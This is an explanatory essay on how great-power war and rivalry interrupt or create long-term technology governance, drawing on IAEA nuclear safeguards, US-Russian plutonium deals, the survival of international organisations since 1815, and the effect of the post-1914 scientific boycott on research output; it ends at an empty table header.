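# How great-power conflict affects the continuity of long-term technology governance

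## What long-term technology governance needs, and how conflict can interrupt it

Technology governance is the treaties, agencies, standards, inspections, laws and funded research that governments use to steer or limit a technology. Some technologies need governing for decades or centuries, because the danger lasts longer than any government stays in office. Over periods that long, the most powerful states have usually fallen out with each other, and sometimes fought. Their conflicts have stopped inspections, used up budgets and drawn attention away from slow-moving problems. But they have also led governments to found agencies and pay for research that nobody would have funded in calmer years, so the overall effect on governance is not obvious in advance.

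Fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium from which states make nuclear weapons, shows how long the work of governance can last. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Plutonium* gives a half-life of 24,100 years for plutonium-239, the isotope that weapons mostly use. At the start of 2025 the world held about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium, according to *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts. *The Plutonium Challenge* treats even kilograms as a significant proliferation concern. Somebody therefore has to track the material, guard it and eventually dispose of it. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, said any plan for weapons plutonium must settle who safeguards, protects, owns and pays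 for it, and where it is kept. They expected every long-term disposal option to take many years.

Much of the international part of this work falls to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna. Its safeguards are inspections and material accounts that test whether states are keeping civilian nuclear material out of weapons. To do that it needs:

- A mandate. Inspectors may enter a country only because its government has signed a safeguards agreement. The IAEA applied such agreements in 190 states in 2024, but for 15 of them it could draw no conclusion, because an old simplified text limited what it could check.
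- Trained staff. About 800 inspectors carry out almost 3,000 field activities a year, according to Carlson and Tilemann (2026), in *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*.
- Steady money. The safeguards share of the regular budget for 2026 comes to about €172 million, as set out in IAEA's *Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget for 2026*.
- Access to other countries' sites and data. An inspector with a mandate and a salary but no entry permit inspects nothing.
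- Officials who keep the subject on the agenda. Someone in each capital has to defend the budget, and lean on a state that blocks inspectors, even in years when nothing has gone wrong.

Most of the world's weapon-usable nuclear material is outside any international inspection because the states that hold it have nuclear weapons. Its governance has depended largely on what those states do at home and on their agreements with each other, so disputes between them can directly disrupt it.

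### Great powers, war and rivalry

A great power is a state with worldwide interests and the military strength to defend them against its strongest rivals. Which states qualify is a matter of judgement and changes over time. In *Risks from Great Power Conflicts*, Tse (2018) counts the five permanent members of the UN Security Council: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Russia and China. A list for 1914 would include Germany and Austria-Hungary.

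Great-power conflict covers both war between great powers and strategic rivalry short of war. The usual threshold for war comes from Correlates of War, a research project that compiles data on armed conflicts, and is sustained combat between organised armed forces with at least 1,000 battle deaths in twelve months. Rivalry has no numerical threshold. *Strategic Rivalries in World Politics*, by Colaresi, Rasler and Thompson, requires both competition and a perceived military threat from an enemy, and counts some states as rivals even if they have never fought. The Cold War is the clearest example of such a rivalry. France and Germany are not rivals in this sense because, although they have competed for leadership in Europe since 1955, neither sees the other as a threat.

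They observe that a long rivalry changes how each side interprets events, so that even an innocuous step, such as an offer to inspect a laboratory, can look hostile, in this case like espionage. They also observe that rivalries vary in intensity and include periods of cooperation. A governance programme that needs the rival's consent may therefore get it in one decade and lose it in the next.

Some of the most recent evidence comes from great powers' wars against weaker states, such as Russia's war in Ukraine and the American and Israeli attacks on Iran. These wars show how inspections stop or continue under fire. A war between great powers would differ because the states that fund an institution and sit on its board would be fighting each other.

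### Legal survival and working continuity

A treaty or agency has legal survival if it still exists on paper. It has working continuity if it still meets, inspects, publishes and decides, and has the money to go on doing so. Organisations often have the first without the second. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), the political scientist Julia Gray sorted international economic organisations since 1950 into the living, the dead and the "zombies", which endure without doing much. Nearly 38 per cent were zombies. Gray connects the difference to whether an organisation's secretariat can attract talented staff and set policy on its own, an explanation that does not rest on war. In a later policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray proposes comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record as a practical test.

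US–Russian agreements on plutonium show how much an agreement's legal status can differ from what the parties do. In 2010 the two countries committed to eliminate 34 tons each of weapon-grade plutonium. Russia suspended its part in 2016 but did not formally leave until October 2025, so for nine years the agreement existed while Russia did nothing under it. President Putin's 2016 decree also promised that Russia would not use the plutonium for weapons. IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) reports that this promise appears to stand even though Russia has left the agreement. A separate 1997 agreement gives the United States the right to monitor about 15 tonnes of Russian plutonium. IPFM found that it was apparently still in force at the start of 2025, but thought it unlikely that any American inspects the material.

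Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, argues that treaties matter even when states violate them. The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention on a large scale, yet hardly any government now admits to having such weapons, and scientists cannot openly say that they work on them. Trager concedes that nobody can know with much certainty what states would have built without the convention. Still, a surviving legal text gives later governments something to return to, so legal survival is worth recording separately from whether governance continues in practice.

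### Three channels of interruption

Conflict can disrupt governance institutions when governments withdraw from a body, expel a member, suspend meetings or shut inspectors out. Most US–Russian nuclear security work, for example, ended amid rivalry between the two countries. From the early 1990s, the United States paid for better protection of nuclear material in the former Soviet Union. In December 2014, with relations in crisis over Ukraine, Russian officials told their American counterparts in Moscow that cooperation with Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, was over and that Americans would lose access to its facilities. *Most U.S.-Russian Nuclear Work Ends* (Reif, 2015) reports that joint security upgrades at eight sites stopped. Some work continued, including the return of Russian-origin uranium from third countries, and Russia undertook to pay for the rest itself.

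So the guards and fences remained, and the losses were harder to see. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist, pointed out in the Belfer Center's *Rebuilding U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation* that an earlier cut-off, at the Russian defence ministry in 2013, came after the main upgrades but before much of the planned training, testing and maintenance. Without upkeep, equipment decays slowly and outsiders don't notice. The Americans also lost the benefit of Russian expertise. In the 1990s, Russian experts had found a bug in US-supplied accounting software that could make nuclear material disappear from the books.

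War can close off access faster. After the United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran kept IAEA inspectors out of them. In February 2026 renewed fighting halted all the Agency's field work in Iran, and by June inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr power plant. By then the Agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" at the bombed sites, meaning an unbroken record of what material is where, its director general told the Board (IAEA, 2026). The gap covered 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. A break like this outlasts the fighting because returning inspectors must rebuild the record. Inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites on 19 November 2026, when the United States joined three European governments in demanding that Iran readmit them (Murphy, 2026).

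The effects of withdrawal are less predictable. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* (Borzyskowski and Vabulas) finds that some departures hasten an organisation's death, while the exit of a regional hegemon can prompt reform or bring countries back.

**Funding.** Governments can divert a budget or leave their dues unpaid. In the same month that Russia cut off the programme's access to Rosatom, the US Congress voted to withhold the $92.3 million that the Energy Department had requested for nuclear material security in Russia, so both sides were ending the programme.

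International bodies are also vulnerable because a few rich members supply much of their income. According to the EU, unpaid contributions to the IAEA had reached €124.2 million, nearly a third of its regular assessment for 2025. In June 2026 the director general warned that the Agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of its members had not yet paid, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). Carlson and Tilemann mainly blame the United States and China, which together account for 45 per cent of the budget and increasingly pay late. They do not attribute the late payments to rivalry between the two, and they also fault a policy of budget restraint that the large Western contributors began to impose in the 1980s. The case is better evidence that two great powers could easily deprive the Agency of funds than that conflict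 has led them to do so. Voluntary contributions can fill some of the gap, but they give donors more say over what the Agency does.

Long-term technology governance needs political attention, but leaders and senior officials have limited hours, and a war or crisis fills them. Rivalry also leads officials to treat technical programmes as security issues and judge them by whether they help or humiliate the other side. Bunn told The World (2015) that, with relations frozen, no one in Moscow could go on saying that "Russia is a weak country that needs US help to manage its material". The politics of accepting help had changed, although the plutonium was no safer than before.

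Putin's 2016 decree suspending the plutonium disposition agreement used the same framing. According to IPFM's *Russia suspends implementation of plutonium disposition agreement* (2016), the decree cited "unfriendly actions of the United States" and a threat to strategic stability. It also cited US inability to meet its obligations under the agreement. The last of these is an ordinary failure of implementation, so not every breakdown during a rivalry should be attributed to the rivalry.

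In practice the channels overlap. The break of December 2014 involved lost access, a withheld budget and a political climate in which neither side could easily defend the programme, and it is hard to say which of these would have been enough on its own to cause the break.

### Conflict as a source of institutions

The IAEA is a product of the Cold War. President Eisenhower proposed it in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, to protect fissionable material and direct it to peaceful uses, while the United States and the Soviet Union were both enlarging their arsenals. An earlier American proposal for international control, the Baruch Plan, had failed, but rules on nuclear testing and the spread of nuclear weapons eventually followed. Trager adds that the United States shared with the Soviet Union the permissive action link, a device that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation.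 It was in each side's own interest for the other's warheads to be under firm control.

Fear of a rival can thus give governance the urgency it lacks when tensions are low, but it tends to produce institutions that don't limit the most powerful states. Trager observes that arms control generally does not happen when it would limit the power of the powerful, and the non-proliferation rules let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons.

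War can also give an existing agency more to do. Since the start of the war in Ukraine, the IAEA has stationed staff at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant and published over 360 reports on conditions there. Its field work was good enough to support a safeguards conclusion for Ukraine in 2025, as the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna acknowledged. The contrast with Iran suggests that fighting alone does not decide whether inspections continue. Much depends on whether the government whose sites need inspecting wants the inspectors there.

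Funding is the most ambiguous way that conflict affects governance. Tse notes that wars typically speed up technological development, often through public investment. Some of that spending leaves behind laboratories and skills that later serve governance, but it also pays for dangerous technology. Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report* concludes that strategic competition has accelerated such technologies and even caused some of them. It judges that more intense competition probably raises catastrophic risk through most of the routes it examined, but reports much uncertainty about the size of the effects and, for some, their direction.

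### Direct technical risk and risk factors

Direct technical risk is the chance that a technology causes catastrophe through accident, loss of control or misuse, whether or not great powers are in conflict. For example, the Chernobyl reactor exploded in peacetime, and its designers seem to have put efficiency ahead of safety. The most severe outcome is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential.

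Tse treats great-power conflict as a risk factor, which raises the chance of several catastrophes without having to cause one itself. He compares it to smoking, which leads to death in many ways, including lung cancer, and which health researchers count as a risk factor for the global burden of disease. Conflict could similarly lead to extinction through nuclear winter and mass starvation, or less visibly through a failure to coordinate over advanced artificial intelligence, if competitors sacrifice safety research for speed.

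The risks from great-power conflict overlap with direct technical risks. If rivalry ended inspections at a laboratory and an engineered pathogen then escaped and caused a pandemic, the disaster would belong to both categories, just as a smoker's death from lung cancer belongs under both "tobacco" and "lung cancer". Adding the two totals would count it twice. It is therefore more useful to compare how dangerous a technology is when its governance is intact with how dangerous it is after that governance has been interrupted.

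The analogy is weaker as evidence, because researchers established the harm of tobacco by comparing large numbers of smokers and non-smokers, and there is only one world history to study. Conflict also leads states to build institutions, as the IAEA's origins show, so researchers have to judge its net effect on any one danger from individual cases. Conflict can also cause catastrophe without interrupting governance. Nuclear war would remain a danger even if every inspectorate kept its staff and budget.

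## Which international organisations survived the wars of the last two centuries

Single cases such as the Iranian inspections show how war can stop an institution's work, but not how often war ends an institution. *What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020) is the broadest attempt at a count. It tracks 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2006 up to 2016, by which time 216 of them, about two-fifths, no longer existed.

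The data include only organisations with a written charter, at least three member states and their own staff or secretariat. This excludes treaties between two countries, such as the US–Russian plutonium agreements, and bodies that other organisations created. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts an organisation as dead if its founding treaty expired, its members dissolved it, it merged with another body, another body formally replaced it, or it stopped doing anything, usually for ten years or more. An organisation that closed in 1940 and reopened in 1946 therefore counts as having survived, while one whose work passed to a successor in 1946 counts as dead.

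### Death rates in war and peace

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni compares periods in which power shifted quickly between the major states with calmer ones. Both world-war periods run on into the peace settlements, when the victors were deciding which bodies to keep. "Technical" bodies deal with such things as standards, measurement, post and scientific data. The rest deal with security, trade, courts, and economic or social policy. These are her figures for six of the eleven periods:

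| Period | Deaths | All bodies, per decade | Technical | Non-technical | Under ten years old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–1913 | 1 | 3% | 0% | 4% | – |
| 1914–1923 | 16 | 35% | 11% | 46% | 35% |
| 1929–1938 | 15 | 22% | 29% | 24% | 26% |
| 1939–1949 | 19 | 27% | 16% | 38% | 55% |
| 1968–1978 | 16 | 8% | 6% | 12% | 15% |
| 1989–1998 | 48 | 18% | 9% | 18% | 10% |

International organisations were far less likely to survive the world wars than the 1970s or the years before 1914, but most did. In the worst decade, 1914–1923, about two-thirds survived, including almost nine in ten of the technical ones.

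These percentages are based on few organisations. In the case of the Second World War, 62 existed in 1939, and 17 of them had died by the end of 1949. Two others that governments founded after 1939 had also died, making 19 deaths among 64 organisations, or just under 30% over eleven years (27% per decade). This rate is slightly too high because the 64 exclude new organisations that survived, such as the United Nations. For the original 62 alone, the rate is 25% per decade. The technical and non-technical figures in the Second World War row are shares over the full eleven years (4 of 25 and 15 of 39), equivalent to roughly 15% and 35% per decade.

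With numbers this small, chance could account for some of the gap. If the 19 deaths had fallen at random among the 64 bodies, technical organisations would have had four or fewer about one time in twenty. This evidence is only suggestive, and the case for technical bodies rests more heavily on the record of the full two centuries. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni examines that record using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. She compares organisations that died at a given age with those still alive at that age, and estimates how much each trait raises or lowers the rate of dying. She finds that security organisations are more than twice as likely to die as technical ones. A technical mandate and a large membership each remain protective after she allows for other traits. The risk of death is highest in an organisation's first thirty years and has levelled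 off by about fifty.

Some of Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's results don't fit this pattern. Technical bodies died at a higher rate than others in the Great Depression (29% against 24%). At least one of the reported figures must be wrong, because the overall rate is given as 22%, which cannot be lower than the rates of both groups. If the 29% is roughly right, a shortage of money may be more dangerous to technical bodies than a war. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni considers lack of funding a plausible explanation but has not tested it. During decolonisation, from 1956 to 1967, technical and non-technical bodies died at the same rate of 19%. Several of the technical ones had brought colonial powers together with their former colonies to gather statistics or do agricultural research, and the new governments may have seen them as tools of foreign influence.

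In 1939–1949 the organisations that died were slightly more centralised than the survivors (0.6 against 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 3) and covered about as many policy areas, although she had also expected centralisation and broad mandates to help organisations cope with upheaval. Over the full two centuries, broad mandates do seem to help. Youth predicts death less reliably than the 55% suggests, because young organisations died at the same rate as others in 1914–1923 and at a lower rate in 1989–1998.

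The 27% wartime figure also averages together regions where the war was fought and regions that saw little fighting. Most of the organisations that ceased to exist in 1939–1949 had only or mainly European members, while regional bodies in the Americas and Africa were more likely to survive.

### The Danube and the Rhine

The Rhine and Danube commissions come close to a controlled comparison. Both came out of peace settlements, the Rhine commission in 1815 and the Danube commission in 1856. Both kept an international waterway open to shipping and had unusually strong powers. On 14 November 1936 Germany withdrew from the conventions behind both, and from those for the Elbe and the Oder, arguing that the victors of 1919 had dictated the terms. The Elbe and Oder commissions never met again, although nobody officially dissolved them.

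The Danube commission survived several wars. It could collect tolls, borrow from private lenders and issue binding regulations without its members' approval. When the Austro-Prussian War of 1866 brought it close to bankruptcy, it sold bonds against its future toll income. After the First World War, the Allies kept the commission but removed Russia and Turkey and gave seats to Britain, France and Italy.

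None of this protected the commission in August 1940, when Germany declared it dissolved. Governments met in Belgrade in 1948 to discuss bringing it back, but by then the Soviet Union controlled the votes of all but one of the states along the river. It rejected British, French and American proposals for free navigation under a revised commission. The Soviet Union then led the creation of a new convention without the Western powers, and the commitment to free navigation soon faded.

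The Rhine, by contrast, was under Western Allied control after the war. Its commission resumed work and is now the oldest international organisation in the world. Germany had left the Rhine and Danube commissions on the same day, so its exit cannot explain why only one survived. This fits Borzyskowski and Vabulas's finding that withdrawals vary in their effects. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni concludes that the narrow interests of powerful states often decide which institutions survive a major war. The two commissions' fates support her conclusion, but they are only one pair of cases, and the Danube commission's independence and income had saved it in earlier crises.

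The international commission that ran the Cape Spartel lighthouse near Tangier survived two world wars in which members fought on opposite sides. It dissolved in 1958, after Morocco became independent.

### The telegraph and postal unions

Of the 45 organisations that survived 1939–1949, 19 were founded before 1914 and so survived both world wars. Fourteen of those 19 still operate. Most work on standards, measurement, scientific research or post, and none works on security or trade. The best known are the International Telecommunication Union (founded in 1865 as the International Telegraph Union), the Universal Postal Union (1874) and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (1875).

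The telegraph and postal unions kept working during both world wars, but on a reduced scale. Their permanent offices in Bern, in neutral Switzerland, stayed open and kept passing notices between national administrations, but governments stopped holding the conferences at which they revised the rules. The Postal Union held no congress between Rome in 1906 and Madrid in 1920, or between Buenos Aires in 1939 and Paris in 1947. The Telegraph Union held no full telegraph conference between Lisbon in 1908 and Paris in 1925. Membership did not protect the networks themselves, and Britain cut Germany's overseas cables at the start of the war in 1914. The unions did preserve the common rules and the means of administering them, so traffic could resume on known terms when the fighting ended.

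Governments at war kept paying for these organisations partly because technical standards are expensive to abandon, according to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni. Once every post office has built its procedures around one set of rules, leaving means rebuilding them. People also still need letters, weather data and reliable weights in a crisis, and such services usually have little effect on which state is stronger. The oldest unions also benefited from being first. Later bodies for radio, telegraph and telephone cooperation came and went between 1906 and 1963, and eventually ceded their functions to the Telecommunication Union.

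These advantages tend to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The organisations that survived both wars were old, technical and first in their fields, and in 1914 they were already 27 years old on average. A large membership may protect an organisation, or a useful organisation may simply attract members, a possibility Eilstrup-Sangiovanni acknowledges.

Technical work can also become political. The International Copyright Organization had 14 members on four continents and a fairly obscure task, yet it lasted only from 1952 to 1971. It was drawn into a dispute between countries that exported books and poorer ones that imported them. In 2018 President Trump threatened to take the United States out of the Postal Union because its subsidised rates favoured Chinese traders.

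The survival of postal organisations offers only limited reassurance about the governance of dangerous technologies. An agreed format for telegrams gives no member a military advantage over another, but a nuclear inspector's report may expose a weapons programme, so governments have reason to treat an inspectorate as a security body even if its daily work is technical. Security and judicial organisations have the highest death rates in the data.

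### Money and staff

Some organisations lasted because they did not depend on governments for money. The International Bureau of Education, an intergovernmental body since 1929, could not hold its annual conference during the Second World War. Its secretariat sent books to prisoners of war instead, and issued postage stamps to pay for them. By Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's account, it sent over 600,000 books and set up "Internment Universities" in many camps. The organisation remained active, although for several years its work was different from what its members had assigned it.

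Seven governments, soon to be on opposite sides of a war, founded the Bank for International Settlements in 1930 to handle German war reparations, which ended in 1932. When the Second World War began, the bank's board suspended meetings but kept the bank open, promising neutrality. In practice its operations helped Germany, and in 1944 the Bretton Woods conference called for its liquidation. The bank survived because European central bankers lobbied for it, because it earned its own income, and because in 1948 it agreed to hand over looted gold. Its help to Germany shows that keeping an institution running through a war is not always good.

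Bodies without such income were more vulnerable. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni lists the International Exchange Service and the International Institute of Commerce among the organisations whose work became practically impossible in the Depression or the war, because funds ran out and representatives could no longer meet. Her measure of centralisation only partly captures this kind of independence, which may be why centralisation made so little difference in her figures.

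*Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) examines which features protect international organisations, using a sample of 150 from 1815 to 2014. Most were chosen at random, but a few prominent ones, such as the UN and NATO, were added deliberately. Thirty-six of the 150 had died, counted separately from the 16 replaced by a successor and the 9 absorbed into another body. The only clear predictor of death was the size of the secretariat. Over the full period, organisations with more than 50 permanent staff died at an estimated rate of less than a quarter that of smaller ones. Escape clauses, amendment procedures and loosely worded mandates, which negotiators include so that a treaty can adapt under pressure, made no detectable difference.

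Debre and Dijkstra accept that the direction of cause is uncertain. Governments may give large staffs to the organisations they already intend to keep. The staffing data are also incomplete. Exact numbers were available for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the rest had failed. Where the researchers found no sign of a sizeable staff in the literature, they classed the organisation as small. Some defunct organisations could therefore have been classed as small because so little information about them survives, which would exaggerate the protection that a large staff gives.

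War between members did not significantly predict an organisation's death in their results, but the estimate for 1815–2014 is too imprecise to show that war is harmless. It is compatible with war cutting the death rate to about a third or nearly doubling it. The measure also covers fighting between any two members, which is very different from a war among the states that fund the organisation. It records conflict year by year, so it may miss the effect of a war when governments close an organisation only after peace returns.

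In *The Death of Major International Organizations*, Dijkstra and Debre (2022) identified 153 major organisations, meaning those with a large membership, strong legal powers or at least 50 staff. Sixteen of them, or 10%, had died, compared with 33% of minor ones. After checking individual histories, the researchers extended the list of major deaths to 21. They attribute six of these, including the League of Nations, to a more ambitious international order after the Second World War. They attribute only one to disruption by fighting. This was the body that managed the Kagera River basin in East Africa, whose staff had to evacuate because of the war in Rwanda. Three others, including the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact and its economic counterpart, declined with the power that had held them together.

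Other bodies often continued the work of the six organisations that closed after the war. The World Health Organization took over the international list of causes of death, the International Civil Aviation Organization took over the drafting of air law, and a new UN office took over the international map of the world. The high rate of closures in the 1940s therefore partly reflects the building of new institutions. Whether governance continued may depend less on when the old body closed than on whether anyone did its work before the new one took over.

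The records behind this list can be rough. One of the sixteen organisations that Correlates of War marks as dead, a commission against pollution of the Moselle, still has a working secretariat in Trier. Coding rules can also mislead. Debre and Dijkstra treat an organisation as dead if it goes more than ten years without a plenary meeting. Applied literally, that rule would have counted the Postal Union as dead in 1916 and the Telegraph Union as dead in 1918, while both offices in Bern were open.

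### Organisations that exist but do little

The opposite error, counting an idle organisation as a survivor, is probably more common. A count based only on dissolution dates would include a European body for the technical unification of railways among the survivors of the First World War, because it dissolved in 1938. But railways carried troops, and the struggle between France and Germany for control of the body had left it practically deadlocked since 1914.

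Gray gives a similar example from Central America. The Organization of Central American States stopped operating after 1973, amid conflict between El Salvador and Honduras, and re-emerged under another name in 1993. Yet a dataset that other researchers had used to study the effects of regional organisations lists it as existing continuously from 1951 to 1992.

Her own figures suggest how large the error might be. Of the 70 economic organisations she examined, about 52% were alive and functioning, 10% were dead, and the rest were "zombies". She classed an organisation as a zombie if it was still active but its members traded less with each other than a standard economic model predicted from the size of their economies, the distance between them, and ties such as a shared language. This is a reasonable test for a free-trade body, but it has drawbacks in wartime. Fighting between members cuts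 trade whatever the secretariat does, and a body that has found other useful work can look dormant. The West African bloc ECOWAS, for example, achieved little on trade but moved into peacekeeping and became widely respected for it.

Her data start in 1948 and cover only economic bodies, so the 38% does not necessarily apply to technical organisations during the world wars, for which no comparable count exists. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni mentions in passing that many technical organisations fell dormant during the Second World War. This seriously qualifies their low death rate, because the 84% that survived 1939–1949 must include some that did nothing for years.

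The effect of dormancy depends on what an organisation does. A committee on road signs can stop work for six years and resume roughly where it left off, but an inspectorate would lose track of the material it monitors. This happened at the bombed Iranian sites after a much shorter gap in inspections.

In *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, Gray (2026) takes a more hopeful view of stagnation than the word "zombie" implies. She distinguishes life, stagnation, change and decline, and argues that an organisation that keeps meeting while stagnant can preserve its legal authority, institutional memory and channels for coordination, and then adapt when politics allows. Her examples come from peacetime and include the conversion of the body that administered Marshall Plan aid into today's OECD. During the world wars, the telegraph and postal unions preserved something similar without meeting,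 because they had a permanent office in a neutral country.

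## Scientific cooperation after 1914 and after 2022

The telegraph and postal unions kept a reduced service going through both world wars, but after 1914 most scientists lost touch with colleagues in enemy countries. When the fighting ended, the victors kept them apart until 1926. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments again had to decide whether to work with scientists from a hostile state, and their decisions varied by project.

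Economists have measured how much the break in cooperation after 1914 reduced scientific papers and discoveries. The break after 2022 is more useful for studying institutions, because the same shock affected several bodies with very different rules. The conflicts also differ in that the great powers fought each other in 1914, whereas the Western countries in these bodies are Russia's rivals but are not fighting it themselves.

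### How the boycott worked

Science was unusually international before 1914. The leading academies had founded a joint association in 1899, and the Royal Society coordinated a catalogue of nearly every scientific paper, with tables of contents in four languages. The catalogue stopped when the war began. Prominent chemists on both sides worked on poison gas. In October 1914, 93 German intellectuals, 14 of them Nobel laureates in science, signed a manifesto supporting Germany's conduct in Belgium, and the British chemist William Ramsay was already proposing postwar restrictions on Germans.

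*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) reports that Allied scientists organised the boycott themselves. Shortly before the armistice, they declared that they could not resume personal relations with enemy scientists until the Central Powers had rejoined "the concert of civilized nations". At a later conference, more than 200 scientists from 12 Allied countries founded the International Research Council, whose statutes excluded Germany, Austria and their former allies. The council also kept scientists from these countries out of meetings it did not run. Organisers excluded German scientists from every international conference in 1919, about 85% of conferences in 1920 and still about half in 1924 and 1925.

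Mathematicians held their first post-war international congress in 1920 in Strasbourg, which France had just recovered from Germany. No German delegates attended that congress or the next one in 1924. Albert Einstein was the only German invited to the Solvay physics conferences of 1921 and 1924, and he declined the second invitation because none of his German colleagues had been invited.

In 1922, scientists from neutral countries proposed that the International Research Council stop excluding the former Central Powers, but the Allied majority voted them down. The council invited Germany, Austria, Hungary and Bulgaria to join in June 1926. The German academies refused, though the boycott had effectively ended by then. In 1928, Germany sent 106 mathematicians to the international congress in Bologna, more than any country except Italy, the host.

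Allied scientists had set up the research council partly to exclude scientists from enemy countries. In 1931 it became the International Council of Scientific Unions, which later brought American and Soviet scientists together during the Cold War by organising the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58.

After the First World War, journal deliveries and conference access recovered sooner than scientists' use of each other's recent work. Iaria and colleagues measured delivery times from the date stamps that Harvard's librarians put on arriving journals. A leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before the war, about 500 days in 1917 and about 100 days in the early 1920s. By 1927 it was arriving almost as fast as before the war. Some of the delay came from wartime shipping in general, since the British journal *Nature* also slowed, from 10 days to 27. Conferences had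 largely reopened to Germans by 1927, but scientists' use of each other's recent work was still below its pre-war level in 1930, when the data end.

### What the break cost science

To measure the damage, Iaria and colleagues used handbooks from 1900 and 1914 that listed university professors across the world, with their fields and countries. They added the papers and references in 160 leading journals up to 1930, Nobel Prize nominations from 1905 to 1945, and the full text of more than 2.5 million US patents. They sorted countries into Allied, Central and neutral camps, counting the United States as Allied throughout although it entered the war only in 1917.

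One study began with the citations in about 35,000 papers. For each paper, it calculated what share of the references to research from the previous five years came from the author's own country, from allied countries and from the enemy camp. After 1914, the enemy camp's share fell by 22 percentage points relative to the home share, which the study describes as a decline of 85%. The allied share fell by 7 points on the same measure.

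The 85% figure measures the change in the gap between enemy and home citations, not the fall in enemy citations alone. Replacing a reference to a German paper with one to an American paper changes that gap twice, once on each side, which is why the corresponding figure for the very best research, 131%, can exceed 100%. The published estimates imply that the enemy camp's share of references fell from about 26% to about 13%. Scientists' use of recent enemy research therefore fell by roughly half, which is still a very large change.

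After 1914, scientists in the warring camps seem to have cited less of each other's recent work because they did not know about it, rather than out of spite. Their citations to foreign papers from before the war did not drop, and spite would presumably have reduced those too. Scientists in neutral countries also went on citing foreign work as before. The titles of papers from the two camps became less alike, even when chemistry, the field most involved in weapons work, was excluded.

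Even if citations fell, scientists might have made just as many discoveries using research from home. To find out, the study compares fields that had depended on enemy research with fields that had not. Its main example is US biochemists and US biologists. Before the war, 32% of the leading research that US biochemists cited came from the enemy camp, mostly Germany, compared with 6% for US biologists. If losing access to foreign work does harm, the biochemists' output should have fallen more than the biologists'.

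The estimates cover 8,734 scientists who had university posts by 1914, followed from 1905 to 1930. In simplified form, the equation is:

*Output = β₁ × (reliance on enemy research, after 1914) + β₂ × (reliance on allied research, after 1914) + scientist effect + year effect + other controls*

The scientist effect accounts for some people always publishing more than others, and the year effect accounts for anything that affected everyone in a given year, such as the war's general drain on universities. β₁ then measures the extra change among scientists who had relied on the enemy's best work, compared with those who had relied on work from their own country. "Best" means the 1% of papers in each field with the most citations to date.

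For a field like US biochemistry, the estimate implies about 0.15 fewer papers per scientist per year than in a field like US biology, a fall of about a third. For Italian physicists, who had relied on enemy research more than almost anyone, it implies a fall of 55% compared with a hypothetical field that cited leading work only from its own country. The estimated effect is less than half as large when "best" means the top 3% of papers, and smaller again for the top 5%, which suggests that a few outstanding papers mattered much more than the many ordinary ones.

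The study finds falls on three further measures:

- Work good enough for a Nobel nomination. Scientists in the exposed fields had roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of publishing such a paper before the war, and the estimated fall is about the same size, so the chance all but disappeared. This is the most striking result and also the least secure, because the sample contains only 234 nominees. The researchers also had to guess which paper had earned each nomination, and took the nominee's most cited one.
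- New scientific terms in the titles of papers, which stand in for new concepts. US biochemists fell behind by 0.07 standard deviations, a modest amount.
- Terms that inventors later used. The researchers counted how often each new term appeared in US patents granted 15 to 30 years after the paper. The fall was 0.05 standard deviations. "Magnetron", which a US physicist introduced to these journals in 1923, appears more than 9,500 times in later patents and names the device at the heart of microwave ovens.

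The method assumes that without the war the two kinds of field would have followed similar paths. Their paths already differed somewhat before 1914, because the fields that relied on enemy research were improving faster. The sharp reversal after 1914 is therefore hard to attribute to an earlier decline.

The researchers tested several other ways the war could have hurt these fields. Their main result held when they left out chemists and when they controlled for each country's war deaths and for fighting on its soil. They also matched their scientists to more than 6,500 obituaries and found that those who relied on foreign research had not died in greater numbers. The result held among American scientists alone, whose laboratories were far from the fighting, though that evidence is weaker because there were only 11 fields to compare.

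The study is better evidence that losing contact with a leading scientific country does harm than that late journals did the harm. A field that relied on German papers probably also bought German reagents and instruments and sent its students to German universities, and the war interrupted all of these together. The study also cannot clearly separate the effect of enmity from that of distance. Scientists who had relied on research from allied countries suffered about half as large a fall, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14). The estimates compare fields with each other, so they do not measure the loss to world science as a whole.

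The timing nevertheless suggests that research may not recover when a war ends. The gap in citations was slightly wider during the boycott than during the war, and the exposed scientists had not caught up by 1930.

### One invasion and five scientific bodies

In February 2022 Russia was a partner in many international scientific projects. Five of them show how much the outcomes varied. CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, home of the Large Hadron Collider. ITER is an experimental reactor under construction in southern France, meant to show that nuclear fusion can work as a source of energy. The International Space Station has had a crew continuously since 2000. ExoMars was a plan by the European Space Agency (ESA) and its Russian counterpart, Roscosmos, to land a rover on Mars. The Arctic Council is a forum where the eight Arctic states discuss environmental and scientific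 questions.

| Body | Terms of exit | Dependence between partners | Decision after the invasion | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
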